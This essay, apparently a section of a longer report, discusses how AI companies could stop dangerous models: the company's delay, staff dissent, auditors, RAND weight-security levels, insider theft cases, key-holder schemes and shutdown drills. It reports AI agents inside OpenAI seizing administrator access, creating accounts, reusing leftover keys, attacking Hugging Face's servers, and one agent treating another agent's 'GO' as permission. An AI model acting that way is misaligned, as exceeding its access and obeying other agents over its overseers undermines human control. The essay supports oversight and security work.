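Anthropic announced its delay on November 30, eleven days after its stock began trading. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay moves the first stage of training from November to January, and that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted it. He called the six-week delay substantial because rivals are so close. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up almost half of it.

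Anthropic is using the pause to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Separately, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company held back releases because its filters against misuse were not good enough for more capable models.

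Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, which casts some doubt on the idea that shareholders will always punish a company for slowing down. This is weak evidence, because it covers a single day's trading in a newly listed company and the price may have risen for other reasons. Shareholders might also react differently if a company withdrew a model that was already earning billions.

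Customers also put pressure on the company. Second Thoughts points out that stopping a model hurts particular people immediately, while the benefit is an unknown chance of avoiding an unknown disaster. If the stop works, nobody sees the disaster, and the person who ordered the stop may look foolish. The essay suggests giving the decision to someone protected from these pressures, like the range safety officer who decides whether to destroy a rocket that has gone off course. It also recommends setting clear criteria, rehearsing regularly, and making sure no critical service depends on a single model.

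### Staff who object, and people who check

Employees saved Altman's job in 2023, but by late 2026 many were pressing for more caution. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. According to Axios, these models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the companies can fix the problem, while others want training to stop.

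OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point, since OpenAI's agents carried it out without having been released. A company that responds to its employees' fears by keeping a model private and using it for research avoids misuse by customers, but may do little about loss of control.

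Some employees have already left. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, 2026, *AISN #81*). Nolan reports that Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the company's market debut. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed (Digital Market Reports, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*).

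These resignations and reports are good evidence of serious disagreement inside the companies, but they don't establish what the companies would do in an emergency. Staff who think a model is too dangerous to release would presumably be among the quickest to stop it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that halting AI development altogether is neither possible nor desirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. An employee who already believes that nobody can build AI safely has to persuade the company's leaders.

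Employees need a safe way to raise such concerns. Anthropic's policy lets staff report violations anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. It also says the company will not use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop anyone raising safety concerns. At least 200 employees see its full risk reports, but until July every employee with regular clearance could see them. California's Senate Bill 53 bars developers from punishing employees responsible for managing critical safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. These protections matter most before an emergency, because investigating a complaint takes much longer than 30 minutes.

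Outsiders can check whether a company is ready to stop a model. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls employee-like access. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, encourages similar arrangements across the industry. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

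An auditor could time how long the night shift takes to stop a test agent. It could also find out whether anyone had ever overruled a safety team, and tell the board. These findings would be better evidence of a company's willingness to stop a system than a published policy. But the company hires the auditor, the commitments are voluntary, and in an emergency the company's own staff would still have to act.

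### When the leaders intend the harm

These checks assume that the company's leaders want to prevent harm and are, at worst, too slow or too optimistic. If a chief executive deliberately used a model to attack a rival or seize political power, asking the company to stop the model would mean asking the person misusing it. Someone would have to remove the leaders or take away their ability to give the model instructions.

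The board could dismiss the chief executive, but the directors might not know about the attack, and a dismissal can be reversed quickly, as Sam Altman's was at OpenAI in 2023. At some companies the board has little independent power. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has long held a majority of the votes at Meta and could replace directors who opposed him. Police and courts can arrest or restrain an executive, but this takes time and requires a government that isn't helping with the attack.

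Internal safety rules are also weaker against the chief executive. Anthropic's policy guarantees that a board member can receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer, but it doesn't guarantee the same for complaints about the chief executive. The policy does recommend that developers of the most capable models limit what every employee, including the chief executive, can do with them. Anthropic offers this as advice to the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following such advice on its own.

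Leaders have always needed other people to carry out a plan, so employees could obstruct it by refusing to help. AI weakens this protection because a leader with enough capable AI agents may need very few people. The most effective refusals would then come from the few staff who control the servers, credentials and monitoring.

This is one reason to hesitate over advice from Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer who led the *International AI Safety Report*. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he urged safety-minded employees to quit. Quitting denies a company their skills and can warn the public, as Coxon's resignation did. The 2023 revolt also showed how much influence employees have when nearly all threaten to leave at once.

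The case for staying is that only employees can end a run in the middle of the night, refuse an improper instruction or tell an auditor what happened. If the most worried employees leave one at a time, the company can replace them with people who are less likely to do any of this. An employee who has no such power and whose work mainly makes the models more capable has much less reason to stay. Amodei suggests that people can also influence companies by choosing where to work. He asks Anthropic's new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices persuaded them, and says that these rivals then become much more interested in those practices. That could work on a company that competes for cautious staff, but not on one whose leaders would be glad to see them go.

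## Protecting the weights and the power to stop

Employees who are willing to stop a model can do so only while their company holds every copy of the weights and has a working way to shut them down. They lose that ability if a thief copies the weights or an attacker breaks into the shutdown mechanism.

### Guarding a file that people have to use

Model weights are hard to protect because people need to use them. A working model's weights sit in the memory of many chips while researchers study them, engineers make them run faster and customers send requests. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 specialists to examine how a company can keep the weights safe while using them.

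A thief needs only the worst-guarded copy, so RAND recommends keeping the weights in a few central stores and not letting individual researchers make more copies. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects companies to phase this out. The developer also has to trust cloud partners, and customers with installed copies, to guard the weights they hold.

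Most people who work with a model don't need to read its weights. A customer only has to send and receive text. A researcher who trains the model further can send examples and corrections and let the server adjust the weights. RAND therefore recommends that people reach the weights only through hardened interfaces, which are small programs that offer these functions and little else. Somebody has to review each function, because one that reveals a little about the weights each time it runs can reveal a lot over many runs.

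The large size of the weights file also helps the defender. In one of RAND's examples, a server holding the weights can send out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a 1-terabyte model would take about 285 years to copy out, compared with 2 hours 13 minutes over a 1-gigabit connection. A thief might need only a compressed or partial copy. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size, but even a tenth would take more than 28 years to send.

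RAND's other example is looser, allowing up to 50 researchers to each take out 1 gigabyte of results a month. One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to remove a tenth of a 1-terabyte model, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need only two months. RAND also suggests keeping the total below 1 percent of the model's size per year, which for 50 researchers is about 17 megabytes each per month. The lower limit is safer for a company whose agents might take over many accounts at once.

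RAND's specialists disagreed about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would seriously harm research and stop few thieves. Anthropic listed limits on outbound data among the security measures it introduced in 2025. A public chat service has to send out enormous amounts of text, so it can't use such a tight cap and relies more on the hardened interface.

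Companies routinely encrypt weights in storage and when moving them, but ordinary chips have to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing decrypts them inside a trusted execution environment, so even the machine's administrator can't read them while the model is running. RAND's specialists overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for large-scale use.

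Encryption can also help with a permanent shutdown. If a company has encrypted every copy of the weights, it can make them all unreadable by destroying the keys, without finding each disk. This doesn't affect a copy that somebody decrypted and saved earlier.

### RAND's five levels

Companies and their critics usually describe weight security on a scale that RAND introduced in the same study. RAND defines each security level (SL) by the attackers it is likely to defeat, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

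| Level | Attackers it should defeat | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access controls, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, outside security tests, staff on call day and night |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Hardened interfaces, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
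| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, output limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when serving users, eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5, because some of the equipment didn't exist, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Some measures also take years to prepare because they affect how a company builds its data centres.

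The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the highest levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others believed no defence would seriously hinder the most capable states. A company's claim to have reached SL4 is therefore less certain than a claim to have reached SL2.

### Where companies stand in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from spring 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. It credits Anthropic with some measures closer to SL4, such as letting only approved programs run on certain machines. Anthropic also caps outbound data, but it enforces the cap in the network, while SL4 would require enforcing it in hardware. In 2025, the company claimed only that its measures protected the weights against attackers who don't work for a state.

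Other companies' policies are harder to place on the scale. METR compared 12 policies and found commitments on weight security in all but that of the South Korean company Naver. But the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies, noted that Google DeepMind refers to SL2, SL3 and SL4 without specifying the measures, which the company expects to change substantially. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the highest overall grade and fails xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Those grades cover safety as a whole, so a good one doesn't establish that a company's weights are secure.

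Companies have a legitimate reason to withhold details that could help attackers. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits such details, although all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the full version. Because the public can't check the omitted parts, somebody independent has to check them.

The estimate of SL3 is more likely too high than too low. SL3 is supposed to withstand insiders, and in July agents working inside OpenAI gained administrator access to its research systems. Each level also requires stronger defences as attackers improve, so a company that has changed nothing since 2024 may have dropped a level. RAND points out that defences that hold against someone with two secret software flaws may fail against someone with 50, and OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws by themselves.

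Anthropic's 2026 policy names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, as thezvi notes. Williams and Freund explain that the company applies its argument against acting alone to some of its other commitments as well as to pauses. That argument is less convincing for security than for a pause in training. Strict security slows research, but it also stops rivals from stealing the results, so a company has selfish reasons to pay for it.

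*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends starting with internal-only models, which are often the most capable and may have no filters. OpenAI's rule for models rated Critical already covers some of these, but the essay argues that a company might never test a small research version thoroughly enough to learn that it deserves that rating.

### Employees, contractors and spies

An insider already has a login, knows where things are and attracts less suspicion than a stranger. Some insiders do damage without meaning to. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic revealed information about its unreleased Mythos Preview model through a badly configured publishing system in March 2026, and later that month it accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Neither mistake exposed any weights. Software that blocks risky actions by default prevents this kind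 of error more reliably than more staff training does.

The table lists some of the best-documented cases in which someone, or something, misused access to an AI company's secrets.

| Insider | What the insider obtained | What happened next | Frontier weights taken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of a Mistral customer, January 2024 | A compressed copy of an older Mistral model | Copies spread online, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak | Arguably, since the model performed close to the best of its time |
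| Linwei Ding, Google engineer, 2022–2023 | Thousands of pages about AI chips and data centres | A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026 | No |
| Former xAI engineers, 2025 | Source code and other secrets, according to xAI | xAI sued one engineer and then OpenAI. A judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI amend it. | The disputes centred on code and know-how |
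| Contractors working for Anthropic's suppliers, 2026 | Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview | Anthropic cut off their access | No |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Administrator access and stored secrets | OpenAI stopped the agents and rebuilt the affected systems | OpenAI has reported no theft of weights |

There is no publicly confirmed case of an insider stealing a closed frontier model's weights from the company that trained it. The two best-known leaks, of Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model, came from outsiders to whom the developer had given the weights, which is a good reason to limit how many partners receive them. But the public record may be incomplete, because a company might not notice a theft or might keep it quiet. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and the public didn't learn of it until the following year.

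Ding's case shows how long a theft can go unnoticed. Ding uploaded files for about a year while working on AI ventures in China, and Google uncovered the uploads only around the start of 2024, months after they had ended. A company that discovers late that its documents were stolen can still sue and change its plans, but if the stolen file is a set of weights, someone may have been running the model the whole time.

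According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. They had access for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks they could use Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of this in April from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. It could do so because the contractors were using a hosted model and had no copy of the weights.

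Departing engineers pose a different problem because they take their knowledge with them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that a person can share a valuable technique, unlike a file of weights, in a brief conversation. California law generally lets employees join a competitor, so courts have to distinguish stolen secrets from ordinary experience. An engineer's know-how may help the new employer build an equivalent model sooner, though it doesn't provide a copy of the old one.

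States can recruit employees with money, threaten their families, or train candidates years before they apply for a sensitive job. RAND also describes a gradual method, in which someone persuades an employee to do a small forbidden favour and then uses it to blackmail them. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of secretly acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, which wanted information about its critics' accounts. RAND's example of a planted employee, the Motorola engineer Hanjuan Jin, is weaker, because a judge convicted her of stealing trade secrets in 2012 but acquitted her of economic espionage.

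Senior leaders may be able to override the controls. An executive could grant a partner access to the weights, or an investor could press the company into a collaboration that gives outsiders access. At SL4, RAND recommends vetting investors and giving the security team enough authority to refuse such arrangements. This works better if the chief executive, like everyone else, needs other people's approval to copy the weights.

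### Agents with the access of staff

AI agents now write code and run experiments inside the companies that make them, often with credentials like an engineer's. Hundreds of copies can work at once, day and night. When OpenAI cleaned up its systems on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Agents had also changed cloud settings, which might have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

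One agent's break-in can help other agents that had no part in it. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this. After such an incident, a company has to replace every key the agents could have reached and check what they left behind.

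Agents are easier to supervise than people in some respects. A company can record everything an agent does and read its written reasoning, which would be intolerable for an employee. It can also give each agent only the access it needs for one task and withdraw that access afterwards. OpenAI now runs risky code in isolated virtual machines behind two separate network barriers, and has added controls meant to prevent the code from changing those barriers. However, an agent with less access can do less useful work.

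Companies should be especially careful about letting agents approve each other's requests. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's servers because nobody had authorised it. Another agent posted "GO" on a message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission. Some other agents refused to take part. But five copies of one model are much less independent than five people, since a flaw in the model's training affects them all.

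### What the safeguards cost

RAND's example limits for SL3 allow 100 people to run their own code on the weights with capped output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to copy them. Some specialists said the weights could be secure only if access was cut to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impossible.

Vetting means checking the background of people who will have sensitive access, and rechecking it from time to time. It can find a false CV, a criminal record or serious debts, but it will probably miss someone whom a state recruits later. It also delays new employees from starting work. The delay is likely to be longest for foreign staff, because a company may be unable to check records in their home countries.

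Barring foreigners would be simpler, but it would exclude a large share of the researchers at American AI companies. It would also miss people like Abouammo, who was a US citizen. A fairer rule would apply the same checks to everyone with the same access. Staff with relatives in a repressive country also need a way to report threats without losing their jobs, because an employee who expects to be fired for reporting a threat has a reason to hide it.

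Separation of duties means that no single person controls all of a sensitive process. The engineer who writes a change to the code guarding the weights doesn't approve it, and the people who can copy the weights can't edit the logs. This is easy in a large company during office hours, but at night or in a small team, a repair may have to wait until a second person is available.

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, an early policy statement, said the company was adopting two-person controls, and its 2025 measures include them. Reviewing requests takes little time. If 200 researchers each make two requests a week and each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing takes 100 hours a week, or two and a half full-time jobs. Waiting for approval can take much more. If each request takes half a day to approve and the researchers have nothing else to do meanwhile, the team loses a fifth of its working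 time. Impatient reviewers may then approve requests without reading them, in which case the second person adds no protection.

Logging lets investigators see who accessed the weights, and may deter a thief who knows about it. RAND recommends recording every sensitive interaction at SL2, having people check samples at SL3 and protecting the logs in hardware at SL4. The logs cost little to keep but can intrude on staff privacy. They could also reveal which employee spoke to a regulator about a dangerous model, so a company that wants people to report problems should restrict who may search the logs and for what.

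The hardened interfaces may obstruct safety research in particular. RAND notes that popular tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, need full access to the weights. Researchers could use these tools on an isolated network, in a room they can't take electronic storage out of. They would have to work there in person, which would be hard on remote staff. *Closing the AI Security Gap* advises companies to ask staff how stricter security would affect their work, and to offer support such as counselling and flexible hours.

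### Five key-holders and two thresholds

A company can require several people to approve access to the weights. Suppose five people hold keys, and each has a 2 percent chance each year of being compromised through bribery, blackmail or a stolen device. Suppose also that each is unavailable 10 percent of the time, and that what happens to one holder doesn't affect the others.

If access requires three keys, an attacker has to compromise at least three holders. There are ten ways to choose three holders from five, so the chance of compromising exactly three is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98², or about 0.0077 percent. Adding the chance of four or five brings the total to 0.0078 percent. The next table compares this with other rules.

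| Keys needed | Chance that compromised holders could misuse the power | Chance that too few holders are available |
|---|---|---|
| One, with a single holder | 2% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five | 0.008% | 0.86% |
| All five | Less than one in 100 million | 41% |

Requiring three of five key holders to approve access to the weights is a good rule. It makes misuse about 250 times less likely than trusting one person, and too few holders would be available for legitimate use less than 1 percent of the time. That occasional delay is acceptable because legitimate users can usually wait, while a company can never take back leaked weights.

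Stopping the model should need only one key. If it needed three, the key holders would be unable to stop the model 0.86 percent of the time, compared with 0.001 percent if it needed one. The drawback is a 9.6 percent chance each year that a compromised holder could stop the model without good reason. That could be expensive, and hospitals and other critical users would need a backup, but the company could restart the model once it found the mistake. Restarting should need three keys, so that one compromised holder can't undo a justified stop.

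These figures depend on the holders being independent, and an attacker will look for something that affects them all. A chief executive could threaten to dismiss all five, a government could order them all to cooperate, or the devices that store their keys could share a flaw. If an event that compromises every holder has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of misuse under the three-key rule rises from 0.008 percent to just over 1 percent. Adding more holders hardly helps, because nearly all the risk comes from that event.

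The same problem affects stopping. If a network failure cuts off all five people 0.1 percent of the time, the chance that nobody can order a stop is about 100 times the figure in the table. A company can reduce both risks by choosing holders in different cities and departments and giving them different kinds of device. At least one holder should come from outside the company, such as a trustee whom the chief executive can't dismiss. An outside holder may take longer to understand an alert, but this matters less for a stop because any of the others can order it.

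OpenAI is building a system that automatically ends an evaluation if the staff it alerts don't respond within a short time. With this default, an attacker couldn't keep the agents running just by cutting off every key-holder, as long as the alert and the automatic stop still worked.

### Attacks on the stop mechanism

RAND's security levels measure protection against the theft or copying of weights. The study leaves out attacks that alter a model or make it unavailable, so a company could reach SL4 and still have a stop mechanism that an attacker could disable. The stop mechanism therefore needs a separate test.

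An attacker might want to prevent a stop so that an agent can continue, or trigger one to cut off everybody who depends on the model. An attacker might also use the stop mechanism to break in, because it can reach every server. A company can limit this last danger by giving the mechanism no power except to stop things, so that it can't read weights, start a model or change who has access.

The mechanism should also run on separate machines with separate credentials. If it depends on the login system of the cluster it is supposed to stop, an agent that takes over the cluster may take over the mechanism too. OpenAI's report on the July incident recommends assuming that models may attack the controls, and using several independent controls. Cutting the power by hand is a useful last resort for machines the company owns, though it also stops everything else running on them.

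RAND suggests keeping a trusted, read-only copy of security software and frequently comparing it with the version in use. The same check would reveal whether someone had altered the stop mechanism. It wouldn't find a fault already in the trusted copy, so the company also has to test the mechanism by using it.

### Drills and outside tests

A useful drill starts without warning and ends when the last copy has stopped. The company could run harmless test agents on its own and its partners' servers while someone outside the response team keeps a list of their locations. Comparing that list with what the responders found would show whether they missed any. This would catch failures like OpenAI's late discovery of one more version of its July models.

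Responders can't stop a model they don't know about. *Closing the AI Security Gap* therefore recommends that companies keep a full inventory of their internal models, including versions without safeguards and versions trained to misbehave for research. The inventory should also include models that monitor other models. If a monitor belongs to the model family that the company is shutting down, the company needs a replacement monitor ready before the shutdown begins.

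A few successful drills are weak evidence that a shutdown mechanism is reliable. A mechanism that fails one time in ten would still pass 20 drills in a row about 12 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time, a company would need about 300 successes in a row. No company will put its staff through 300 night drills, but software can stop a small test workload every day and complete 300 tests in ten months. OpenAI is adding automated checks that regularly test whether its controls work. Staff can rehearse the human decisions less often, perhaps every few months.

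Outside testers are more likely to look for weaknesses that the company would prefer not to find. At SL3, RAND recommends a well-funded, elite external team that has access to the designs and code and also tests what an insider could do. Such a team could also test a stop mechanism by instructing an agent in an isolated environment to keep running and checking whether the mechanism still stops it, since an agent that cooperates in every drill may not do so in an emergency.

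The testers could then publish the slowest time and the number of copies missed, and give the technical details only to the company and its regulators. Customers and officials could compare companies on those two numbers without learning how the mechanisms work.
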